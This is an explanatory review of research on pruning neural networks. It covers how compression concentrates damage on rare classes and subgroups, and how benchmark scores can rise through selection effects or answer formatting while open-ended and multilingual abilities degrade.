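The team removed the smallest weights gradually during training, whereas developers usually cut weights from language models in one pass. Besides ImageNet, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and CelebA, celebrity portraits that the networks had to classify as blond or not blond. With 90% of the weights removed, PIEs made up 2.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, 10.3% in ImageNet and 16.2% in CelebA.

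The table gives the ImageNet results. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

| Change to the networks | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
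| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning 70% of the model's weights lowered average accuracy by only 1.7 points, but it concentrated the damage in a small number of classes. For more than a third of the classes, the change in accuracy differed from the average change. Some of these classes did better than average and others did worse, and the relative losses were much larger on average than the relative gains.

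Rounding the weights to 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it produced about as many PIEs as removing half the weights, which casts doubt on the results for the lighter cuts. The significance test has a 5% threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The 30% row could therefore consist almost entirely of noise from training, but the figures for 70% and 90% are too high for that explanation.

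PIEs were also hard for the unpruned networks, which correctly classified 76.8% of all test images but only 39.8% of the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity. Most of these images were already borderline cases before pruning, so they are poor evidence that pruning can completely remove an ability the network had fully mastered, as in the calendar example.

### Do the rarest cases suffer most?

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on CelebA, compared groups of people. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond, rose by a relative 50% for men and 6% for women. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, and blond women 14%. The researchers conclude that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to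 preserve the overall score.

The underlying rates make that conclusion less clear. The false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women, so the large relative difference comes from changes of less than half a percentage point. The opposite error, failing to recognise blond hair, was much more common. The unpruned networks missed 63% of blond men, and pruning raised this to about 68%. For blond women the figure rose from 19% to about 27%, a larger increase in both absolute and relative terms. Overall accuracy hid uneven damage, but the smallest group did not lose the most on every measure.

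In medical images, the loss is more strongly linked to rarity. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 networks on each of two collections of chest X-rays, labelled with 19 or 20 findings. The rarest findings had fewer than 100 training images and the most common had over 70,000. They scored the networks by average precision, which is more informative than accuracy when most patients don't have the disease. The mean score across all findings did not fall significantly until they had removed 65% of the weights from networks trained on one collection and 60% from networks trained on the other.

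Rare diseases lost precision sooner than common ones. The rank correlation between how common a class was in training and the sparsity at which it lost a fifth of its precision was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. The mean already gives every class equal weight, so a developer can't rely on reweighting alone to reveal such losses. Diseases that often appear together in the same patient also tended to decline together. A rare disease that usually accompanied a more common one could therefore lose precision later than its frequency suggested.

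One response is to set a limit, before pruning, on how much accuracy can change for each subgroup. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does this and reports that it works with hundreds of subgroups. The method requires the developer to know the groups and have labelled examples of each.

### The same test on text

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models that classify text rather than write long answers. It tested BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters, and BiLSTM, an older type of network with about 650,000, on four datasets: film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences (SNLI), news articles (Reuters) and abstracts of computer science papers (AAPD).

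The researchers tested eight pruning methods, which ranked weights by size, by their estimated effect on the training error, or at random. Some methods pruned before training, and others pruned in three rounds with retraining in between. The researchers removed between 20% and 99% of the prunable weights and trained 30 versions of every combination. The experiment took 9,840 runs and about 28,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why nobody has repeated it with large language models.

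In SNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows BERT's results with the pruning method that generally lowered average scores the least. The unpruned model's accuracy on the whole test was 90.1%.

| Prunable weights removed | Pruned model, all items | Share of items that are PIEs | Unpruned model, PIEs only | Pruned model, PIEs only |
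|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.2% | 3% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 5% | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 70% | 85.7% | 8% | 69.2% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 13% | 75.2% | 17.3% |

Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered accuracy on the PIEs by 33.4 points. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that most of the damage is always in a small subset of the data and that the average hides it.

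Part of this contrast follows from the definition of a PIE. The two groups' most frequent answers differ only on PIEs, so any change in the accuracy of those answers must come from the PIEs. The film reviews have only two possible answers, so one group must be right about each PIE and the other wrong. The two PIE accuracies reported for IMDB add up to 100% in every comparison, which suggests that they measure the accuracy of each group's most frequent answer rather than the average accuracy of individual models.

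On that reading, the answers to about 5% of SNLI's 9,824 test items, or 490, changed in the 50% row. Roughly 310 went from right to wrong, 150 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The net loss of 160 items hides a gross loss almost twice as large. In the 20% row, the two directions nearly cancel, with about 140 items lost and 130 gained, which is close to what one would expect from noise between two groups of networks.

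Checking only the PIEs can also miss a loss. When the same method removed half of BiLSTM's weights, average accuracy on SNLI fell from 77.8% to 75.0%, yet accuracy on the PIEs rose from 36.6% to 52.9%, so the loss was on other items. If 28 of 30 unpruned networks get an item right and only 20 of 30 pruned ones do, the majority is still right and the item isn't a PIE. But a third of the pruned networks now get it wrong, and a developer who releases only one pruned network could release one of those.

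The results on rarity also differ from those for X-rays. In the two datasets that sort documents by topic, PIEs were spread across topics roughly in proportion to each topic's frequency, except that the most common topic had fewer than its share. But an input on a common topic can still be rare in other ways, such as containing unusual sentences.

### Are the affected examples just bad questions?

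A critic could argue that pruning merely changes the answers to questions that had no good answer. If an image is mislabelled, a pruned network that starts to recognise it correctly will appear to have got worse. And if a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other has hardly lost an ability.

The human study in the 2019 paper partly supports this. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 ImageNet photographs without knowing which were PIEs. They judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the PIEs and 8.9% of the other images. They also judged that 59.2% of the PIEs, compared with 39.5% of the others, contained several objects, so more than one label might be reasonable. Wrong labels can't explain most PIEs, since about 80% had adequate labels, but ambiguity may be involved in more than half. An image could fall into several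 categories, and 43.6% of PIEs, against 8.9% of other images, required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Those distinctions have correct answers, so a model that can no longer make them has lost a real ability.

For the X-rays, the objection has less support. Holste and colleagues picked the 5% of images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most about the ranking of the diseases. Six radiologists reviewed 120 of these and 120 other images. They fully agreed with the label for 55% of the first group and 57.5% of the second, a difference well within chance. They also rated the first group slightly harder to diagnose and slightly lower in quality, but neither difference was significant. With so few images, a moderate difference in label quality is still possible. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common among the high-disagreement images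 as among the rest.

There is no comparable check for text. Tropeano and colleagues measured how difficult the PIEs were to read. On SNLI, averaged over the pruning methods, PIEs scored at most 3% harder on the readability formulas and were at most 2% longer. They also found that PIEs were concentrated among the most "influential" training examples, and argued that pruning therefore harms the data that matter most for learning. But they measured influence as the distance between the model's prediction and the label during training. That distance would also be large for a mislabelled example, so it cannot distinguish a valuable hard case from an error in the data.

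Individual items show both kinds. One SNLI pair describes seven people rafting down a river and then seven men and women in a yellow boat. The unpruned model labeled the second sentence as following from the first, which is an easy mistake, and the pruned model correctly labeled it "neutral". In another pair, a woman is painting a mural, and the second sentence states that a woman is painting. The unpruned model correctly labeled the second sentence as following from the first, but the pruned model labeled it a contradiction, an error that neither ambiguous wording nor a faulty label can explain.

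## How can a benchmark score rise when abilities are lost?

If a test has $n$ items, and pruning turns $G$ wrong answers right and $L$ right answers wrong, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \frac{G - L}{n}.$$

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After pruning, it gets 60 of the other 300 right but misses 40 that it used to answer correctly. Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, even though the model has lost 5.7% of its original correct answers. The same two-point rise could come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 220 gains and 200 losses.

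If the model also goes from 800 to 500 correct answers out of 1,000 on a second task that nobody scored, such as translating contracts, its correct answers on the two tasks together fall from 1,500 to 1,220, but the developer sees only the two-point rise on the first task.

A score can rise because the deleted component was hurting performance on the tested task. The developer may also have chosen the deletion to suit one kind of question, which produces a real gain on those questions but not on others. Sometimes the deletion changes the form or length of the answers, and the grading software accepts more of them. The developer may also have tried many deletions and kept one that scored highest by chance.

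### Deleting a component that works against the task

Deleting one of the counterweights described earlier can make the right answer more likely. Training can keep such a component because it helps on other text. For example, a component that promotes common words like "the" would improve most predictions but make a rare name less likely when that name is the right answer.

An early demonstration came in 2023, with a method called LASER. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, simplified one weight matrix at a time instead of deleting whole layers. Any matrix $W$ equals a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

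$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

LASER keeps the first few terms and drops the rest. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, keeping about 1% of the terms in one feed-forward matrix of the last layer raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1% to 24.0%. CounterFact is a set of factual prompts, such as one about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Zeroing the smallest weights in late feed-forward blocks had a similar effect, so the gain doesn't depend on this unusual kind of deletion.

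On the questions that LASER corrected, the intact model mostly answered with words like "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the terms that LASER drops, the model produced either these generic words or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that the matrix holds conflicting answers, and that the conflict leads the model to output a generic word. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data, which fits this account.

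The scoring may also have contributed. GPT-J could write only one token, so an answer that began with "the" failed even if the next word would have been right. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens, and it gained only 2.0 points on the same dataset, from 35.6% to 37.6%. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the scoring mattered.

Sharma and colleagues state that the set of correctly answered questions "only grows" as LASER drops more terms, which would make $L$ zero on CounterFact. This can't hold at every level of deletion, because they also saw accuracy dip when they dropped 99.95% of the terms. They also measured perplexity outside the target tasks, on the Pile, which supplied GPT-J's training text. It rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after changes to one type of feed-forward matrix and to 4.9 after changes to the other. They wrote that they did not yet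 fully understand what this rise corresponds to. They tested eight datasets but searched for a new deletion for each one, and the best layer differed between them. The results therefore don't show how a model adjusted for one dataset performs on the other seven.

When GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, LASER raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%. But the average log-loss on the correct word also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20, so the word's typical probability fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. The score only compared the probabilities of "male" and "female", so accuracy could rise even though the correct word became less likely overall.

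### Choosing the best of many deletions

Suppose that no deletion really improves a model, but each one randomly changes whether 10 of its 100 validation answers are correct, with gains and losses equally likely. For a deletion picked in advance, the net change averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ points. But a developer who tests 32 deletions and keeps the best should expect an apparent gain of about $2.07 \times 3.2 \approx 6.5$ points, because the largest of 32 random values lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean.

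In general, if $F$ of $n$ answers change and the developer tests $m$ deletions,

$$\text{expected apparent gain} \approx \frac{e_m \sqrt{F}}{n},$$

where $e_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives this gain in percentage points if each deletion changes 10% of the answers.

| Validation questions | One deletion, picked in advance | Best of 32 | Best of 200 |
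|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The calculation treats the deletions as independent. Real deletions often change the same answers, so the effect is usually smaller. On new questions the expected gain is zero, because the original gain came from luck on a particular set of questions.

LASER's standard search covers two types of matrix, every layer and seven strengths, for a total of 392 candidates in GPT-J. Sharma and colleagues used 20% of each dataset to choose among them and reported results on the other 80%. For CounterFact, that left more than 52,000 test prompts, so a gain of 11 points can't be due to luck.

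Testing a pruned model on new questions from the same benchmark can't rule out specialisation, because a deletion that improves performance on one kind of question will also improve it on new questions of that kind. For example, Salim and colleagues found that pruned versions of gpt-oss-20b outscored the intact model, but no one could tell from the scores alone what those versions had lost on other tasks.

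### TALE, a search for deletions that raise the score

Naim, Sharma and Asher (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, built a pruning method, TALE, around such a search. It tests the intact model with each layer removed in turn, measuring accuracy on a validation set. It then permanently deletes the layer whose removal gave the highest accuracy and repeats the procedure on the shortened model. The search ends when any deletion would bring accuracy below that of the intact model. Deleting five layers from a 32-layer model and then rejecting a sixth takes 177 tests.

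They applied TALE to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the best pruned model outscored the intact one in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark. One of the most striking gains came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K-Hard, a set of GSM8K problems with more than five premises. In the revised version of the paper, deleting only layer 3 raised the score from 39% to 59%. With a different split of the data, the same deletion raised it from 15.07% to 37.08%. These gains are surprising because Shrestha and colleagues found that removing some single layers harms arithmetic in the same model.

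Naim and colleagues explain the gains with *mutual information*, which measures how much a layer's output $X$ reduces uncertainty about the right answer $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known, and the difference between them is the information $X$ gives about the answer. The researchers estimated this information by training a classifier to predict the answer from each layer's output. The estimate dropped sharply in several layers. Deleting the layer that TALE removes first raised the estimate at the next layer, so they conclude that some layers obstruct information about the task.

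This is weak evidence for the explanation. TALE deletes a layer because the model answers better without it, so a classifier should also find the answer more easily in the shortened model, whatever the reason for the improvement.

Luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points from one deletion, but it may have inflated the smaller gains in the first version. For every combination in that version, the researchers also report the shortest model that still matched the intact one. None of these models scored below the intact model, and several matched it to the second decimal, such as 54.87% on MMLU with nine of Llama's layers removed. Some should have scored lower on questions that weren't used in the search, and in the revised results some do. The best pruned versions of Mistral and of Lucie, a model from a French-led project, still beat the intact models on all nine benchmarks.

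The revised version also reports five repeated runs, and the scores typically varied by less than half a point. But the runs differed only in the random seed used to generate the answers, so they don't show how much the scores would change with other questions.

### How good was the intact model?

Shrestha and colleagues report 79.3% on GSM8K for the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas one of the TALE tables lists 15.07% for the same version of the model under the label "GSM8K". The two papers used different questions. The main TALE results also list 15.07% as the score on GSM8K-Hard, so the figure belongs to the harder subset.

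The prompt and the limit on answer length also affect the score. Naim and colleagues told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer after four hash signs. In the revised experiments, they also cut answers off after 200 tokens. A model that solved a problem correctly but reached the limit before giving its answer, or put the answer somewhere else, would get no credit.

Their own tests with other prompts and software allow a better comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same Llama model.

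| Test | Intact | Best pruned | Layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hard, no solved examples, first version | 15.07 | 37.08 | 1 |
| GSM8K-Hard, no solved examples, revised version | 39.0 | 59.0 | 1 |
| GSM8K, no solved examples, a standard testing program | 43 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GSM8K-Hard, eight solved examples | 60.67 | 60.67 | 0 |

With eight solved examples in the prompt, the intact model scored higher than any of the pruned models without them, and no deletion improved its score further. The intact model could therefore already solve many of the problems it failed without examples. Solved examples show how long an answer should be and where to put the result, so its low scores without examples were probably due largely to unfinished or badly formatted answers. But examples can also improve the reasoning itself, so this comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

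The gap between the two baselines without examples, 15.07% and 39%, is also larger than the gain from deleting layer 3 in either case. In the first version, the scores of 37.08% and 60.67% match 33 and 54 correct answers out of 89, and several other GSM8K-Hard scores fit the same total. If the test had 89 questions, the standard error would be about five points at most. Using different questions could then explain part of the 24-point gap between the baselines, but probably not all of it.

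Naim and colleagues acknowledge that their answer format could lower the scores. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the same rules applied to every model. But it is fair only if deleting a layer leaves the share of acceptable answers unchanged, and Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a single layer can change the average length of answers.

Suppose the intact model solves 75% of the problems but gives only 52% of those solutions in an acceptable form within the limit. Its score is $0.75 \times 0.52 = 39\%$. If the pruned model solves only 65% but gives 91% of those solutions in an acceptable form within the limit, it scores 59%, which is 20 points higher even though it is worse at mathematics. The solving and formatting rates are invented, but the resulting scores match the reported ones. Counting how many answers were cut off or lacked the four hash signs would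 show whether something similar happened.

The multiple-choice results suggest the same thing. Without solved examples, the intact Lucie scored 21.36% on MMLU, less than the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to write one of the four letters. Deleting eight layers raised the score to 42.98%. With five solved examples, the intact model scored 41.02% and the best pruned one 43.44%, so the gain from pruning shrank from 21.6 points to 2.4.

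Other gains did not shrink. On a BIG-Bench task in which the model judges whether logical expressions are true, TALE raised Llama's score from 75.2% to 83.6% without solved examples and from 70.0% to 83.6% with them. The gap on GSM8K-Hard also remained after further training, when the intact model scored 42.70% and a model that had lost one layer before training scored 53.96%. The difference is about ten answers out of 89, and both scores are below the 60.67% that the intact model reached with solved examples. Some layers may therefore actually hurt performance on particular tasks, though TALE's largest gains are poor evidence of this.

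A low baseline can also make deletions look harmless. In the first version of the TALE results, the intact Qwen-2.5-7B scored only 7.8% on GSM8K-Hard, and TALE could delete five layers without lowering that score. Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar step-by-step search on the same model, guided by GSM8K training problems. Their intact model scored 89.4% on GSM8K, but only 2.1% with seven layers removed and before any further training. They deleted a fixed number of layers, whereas TALE would have stopped earlier, but a score that starts at 7.8% can't fall by 87 points under either method.

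### The same deletion on other tasks

Naim and colleagues removed single layers from Llama and tested each shortened model on all nine benchmarks to see which tasks depend on which layers. Removing layer 3 improved the model's score on GSM8K-Hard but lowered it on MATH500, another set of math problems. Removing layer 11 had the opposite effect. Removing an early layer (1, 2 or 3) brought accuracy on commonsense tasks close to zero. The deletion that raised the score from 39% to 59% therefore also left the model hardly able to answer commonsense questions in this test.

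Random guessing among CommonsenseQA's five options would get about 20% right. A score near zero suggests the model no longer wrote a valid answer letter, so it may have kept some knowledge that this test couldn't detect. A user who asked the model such a question would still get no usable answer.

The researchers also looked for layers they could delete for several tasks at once. They grouped related benchmarks and deleted the layers that TALE had marked as removable for at least three quarters of the benchmarks in a group. This removed four layers for the first four benchmarks in the table and five for the last two.

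| Benchmark | Intact Llama | Best model pruned for this benchmark | Model with the shared deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 87.0 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.9 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| WinoGrande | 54.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 |
| BoolQ | 85.0 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| BIG-Bench | 75.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 |

Naim and colleagues conclude that a general deletion can speed up the model without much loss of accuracy. The results on ARC and BoolQ support this, but scores fell by 7.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 8.0 on BIG-Bench. Deletions chosen specifically for each of those two benchmarks had raised its score.

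Removing the layers in the shared deletion had done no harm when TALE removed others along with them. For CommonsenseQA, TALE had found a set of six layers whose removal left a score of 73.1%. The shared deletion removed four of those six and left 64.7%. On BIG-Bench, removing only five of a set of eleven layers left a score eight points lower than removing all eleven. Because layers interact, making only some of a set of deletions can do damage even when making all of them leaves a high score.

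Perplexity would have been a poor warning of such losses. After TALE removed about 10% of each model's layers, Llama's perplexity on WikiText rose only from 24.6 to 24.9, and Lucie's fell from 46.1 to 36.4.

### When losing other abilities does no harm

Naim and colleagues acknowledge that each of their pruned models is specialised to one task. They see this as useful where a model has a single job, such as in a system that combines several models with separate roles. If a company uses a model only to sort customer emails, it loses nothing when the model can no longer write poems or solve equations. A higher sorting score is a real improvement for that company, and it doesn't need to test the other abilities.

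The argument holds if the developer's test resembles the requests the model will receive. An email sorter may need to handle misspellings, sarcasm or a message in Swahili. If these are missing from the test, pruning can destroy abilities that the job requires.

A task can also be narrower than its name suggests. Deleting layer 3 helped Llama with one collection of mathematics problems and hurt it on another, so a developer who wanted a "mathematics model" could not have relied on either result alone. A gain on one task also doesn't justify the deletion if someone later uses the model for a different job or publishes it as a smaller general-purpose version of the original.

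Even for a single fixed task, a pruned model should be compared with the intact model under its best prompt. On GSM8K-Hard, adding solved examples to the prompt brought the intact Llama to about the same score as deleting a layer did in the revised experiments, without affecting its other abilities. But the examples make every prompt longer, whereas deleting one layer saves about 3% of the computation, so a developer who handles millions of short requests might still prefer the pruned model.

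## Which abilities fail while multiple-choice scores hold?

A pruned model can often still pick the right answer from a list when it no longer writes that answer without the list. Multiple-choice scores are least likely to reveal losses in open-ended answers in several languages other than English and in tasks that need a long written solution, such as competition mathematics.

### The same questions in both formats

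Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after using the pruning method Wanda to zero half its weights. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a collection of questions about encyclopedia passages, and tested the model on every question in both open-generation and multiple-choice formats. In open generation, the model could write up to 32 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. In multiple choice, the options were the right answer and three answers to other questions in the same language.

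Pruning made written answers much worse in Swahili and barely worse in English. Among questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in writing and under multiple-choice scoring, the team counted those that the pruned model still got right under multiple-choice scoring but could no longer answer in writing. In English this was 12% of the questions. The table gives the share for four other languages, and how far the pruned model's written answers fell behind the intact model's, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

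| Language | Right only under multiple-choice scoring after pruning | Gap in written answers, no example | Gap with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

The question about when the Azores were discovered is one of these cases.

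Wen and colleagues tested whether multiple-choice scores held up because the wrong options were too easy to rule out. They replaced those options with the answers whose spelling most resembled the right one. Pruning then lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, compared with a drop from 90.0% to 86.8% with the ordinary options. The share of questions that the model could now answer only under multiple-choice scoring hardly changed with the harder options.

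They also tried a format between the two, in which the prompt listed the four options and the model had to write its answer. Because the formats start from different accuracies, they divided each drop by the most that format could lose. The relative drop was 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 for writing with the options in view and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring, so the damage was smaller in formats that gave the model more help.

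### Demoted or erased?

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually demotes an answer instead of erasing it, as a few competing tokens move just ahead of the right one. On questions that the pruned model got right only under multiple-choice scoring, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the whole vocabulary. It should have ranked far lower if pruning had erased the answer. The median rank was 17 on questions that even the intact model had failed.

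Greedy decoding never picks the third-ranked token, so the team also tried sampling, which picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. They drew ten answers to each of 100 questions per language and counted a question as recoverable if any of the ten was right. In Russian, the pruned model's accuracy was 28% with greedy decoding, but 60% of the questions were recoverable. In Swahili, the figures were 39% and 74%.

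The intact model also does better with ten attempts, so the effect of pruning is the change in each figure. Across all nine languages, pruning reduced greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, a net loss of about 82 of the 900 questions. The share of questions the model could answer correctly within ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, or about six questions. Pruning therefore hurt the model's first answers far more than its ability to produce a correct answer within ten attempts.

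The solved example in the prompt had a similar effect. It cut the Swahili gap from 23.5 points to 5.5, though it may have helped partly by showing how short an answer should be.

These results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge than the word "erased" suggests. Every prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model that had lost the date of the Azores' discovery could still have found it in the text. The passage also makes the right token more likely, which helps to explain its high rank. The experiment therefore tests whether a pruned model can find an answer in the prompt and write it down. It doesn't measure how many facts survive in the weights.

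### What counts as lost?

A right answer ranked third doesn't help a chatbot user who sees only one answer. If the product always takes the most probable token, every user who asks this question will read "the 15th century", even if "Around 1427" was almost as probable. For those users, the pruned model has lost the ability to answer the question, whether pruning erased the right answer or only lowered its rank.

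Drawing ten samples doesn't solve the problem either, because a user would have to choose among them without knowing the right answer. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers and could check whether any sample was correct. Choosing the most frequent answer helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it fails when, for example, two samples are correct and five give the same wrong answer.

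The distinction matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, because a better prompt or a different decoding method may recover a demoted answer, while an erased one has to come from outside the model. It therefore makes sense to report the prompt, decoding method and number of attempts with any claim about a lost ability. Under greedy decoding, the Swahili loss is large with no example in the prompt and about a quarter of that size with one.

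### Where the demotion account fails

Some losses look more permanent. The pruned model failed 560 of the 900 questions under greedy decoding, and sampling ten answers recovered 30% of those failures. The recovery rate was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the largest share of questions that the model could answer only under multiple-choice scoring, and the solved example barely helped there. Wen and colleagues suspect that tokenization plays a part. When a word is split into many small tokens, the model must get more tokens right in a row to answer correctly.

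Model size also matters, at least in the Qwen3 family. Among models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two largest (8 and 14 billion) lost more in open generation than under multiple-choice scoring. The smaller models lost at least as much under multiple-choice scoring, so a multiple-choice benchmark would have shown the damage. The difference may arise because larger models store the relevant information more than once, but the experiment didn't test this.

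The size at which the pattern begins differs between model families. Phi-3-mini is smaller than the Qwen models that show the gap, yet 50% of the questions it had answered correctly in both formats were later correct only under multiple-choice scoring. The figure was 39% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-8B.

Calibrating Wanda on a balanced mixture of languages instead of English raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and written answers, but the average gap between them stayed at about 44 points. A developer who has chosen good calibration text therefore still needs to check written answers separately.

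### Why small internal changes alter the text

Pruning often changes a model's internal vectors very little, which makes garbled output surprising. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, offer an explanation that follows the damage through three stages. The first is the final vector of the residual stream, $h$. The second is the list of logits, $z = Wh$, with one score for every token in the vocabulary. The third is the list of probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits:

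$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading tokens.

At each step of a generated text, they replaced one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B with its pruned version and measured how much each of the three lists changed. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The vectors and the logits stayed very similar except when the change was in the first or last layers. The probabilities varied much more. For small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits, they derived an approximation for the distance between the old and new probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

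$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}.$$

The variance weights each token by its original probability, so an uneven change among the logits of the few most probable tokens has a large effect. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the effect at $T = 1$.

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
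|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10.0 | 9.7 | 55% | 40% |
| Competitor | 9.8 | 10.1 | 45% | 60% |
| Unrelated word | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 0% | about 0% |

The two lists of logits are almost identical by cosine similarity (0.9996). The probabilities have a lower similarity of 0.957, and the competitor now has the highest probability.

In this example, though, the competitor already leads in the logits. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding it can't make the model pick a wrong one. The error occurs because two tokens have nearly equal logits, and a similarity score computed over the whole vocabulary is too coarse to detect it. The amplification that He and colleagues describe matters directly when a system samples its tokens. For greedy decoding, their result is better read as a warning that high similarity inside a pruned model is weak evidence that it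 will pick the right next word.

Multiple-choice scoring avoids many of these near-ties. In the multiple-choice prompts that He and colleagues examined, the letters A to D were mostly not among the most probable tokens. Pruning changed their probabilities less than those of the top tokens, and the most probable of the four letters often stayed the same.

### One wrong token leads to another

Open generation is also vulnerable because a wrong token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. He et al. removed eight attention parts from Qwen-2.5-7B and compared it with the intact model as both wrote an answer. The two models were much more similar at the first token than at later ones.

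Some of that later difference is harmless. If one model begins with "Natalia sold" and the other with "In April", their internal vectors will differ from then on, even if both solve the problem. The generated text is clearer evidence. The question was how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. With four attention parts or four feed-forward blocks removed, the model still answered 72. With eight attention parts removed, it began a sentence and then produced a string of digits and symbols. With eight feed-forward blocks removed, it kept repeating "and your".

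They also removed eight attention parts or eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B and compared the scores on both kinds of test.

| Test | Intact | 8 attention parts removed | 8 feed-forward blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open, short factual answers | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
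| Average of five tests with written answers | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The middle column is the most dangerous case for a developer, because the multiple-choice average rose by half a point while the average for written answers fell by about 40%. In the last column, the multiple-choice average fell by five points, but a drop of that size wouldn't suggest that the model had stopped solving word problems altogether.

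Unlike Wen and colleagues, He and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in both formats. GSM8K tests arithmetic and BoolQ tests reading, so the difference in subject may explain part of the contrast. But it is a poor explanation for the whole contrast, given the result on NQ-Open, where answers are short and need no calculation.

### Long reasoning

If errors build up as a model writes, long answers should suffer most, and damage too small to notice in short answers could ruin them. For example, if each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, an answer of 30 tokens would have a 97% chance of containing no such mistake. That chance would fall to 61% for 500 tokens and below 1% for 5,000. This calculation is too pessimistic for reasoning models, which often go back and fix errors.

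Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, using three methods of choosing or merging layers. When they used one of these methods, ShortGPT, on Qwen3-8B, the model's MMLU score declined gradually as they removed more layers. But its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, dropped sharply after they removed the first layer and was near zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers.

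Removing layers can weaken *test-time scaling*, the improvement a model gets from more computation while it answers. Qwen3-8B still improved with longer reasoning after losing one layer, but barely improved after losing two or three. The weaker s1.1-7B was badly affected by losing just one. With two or more layers missing, Qwen3-8B also did much worse than the intact model, even when it could make up to 32 separate attempts at each problem.

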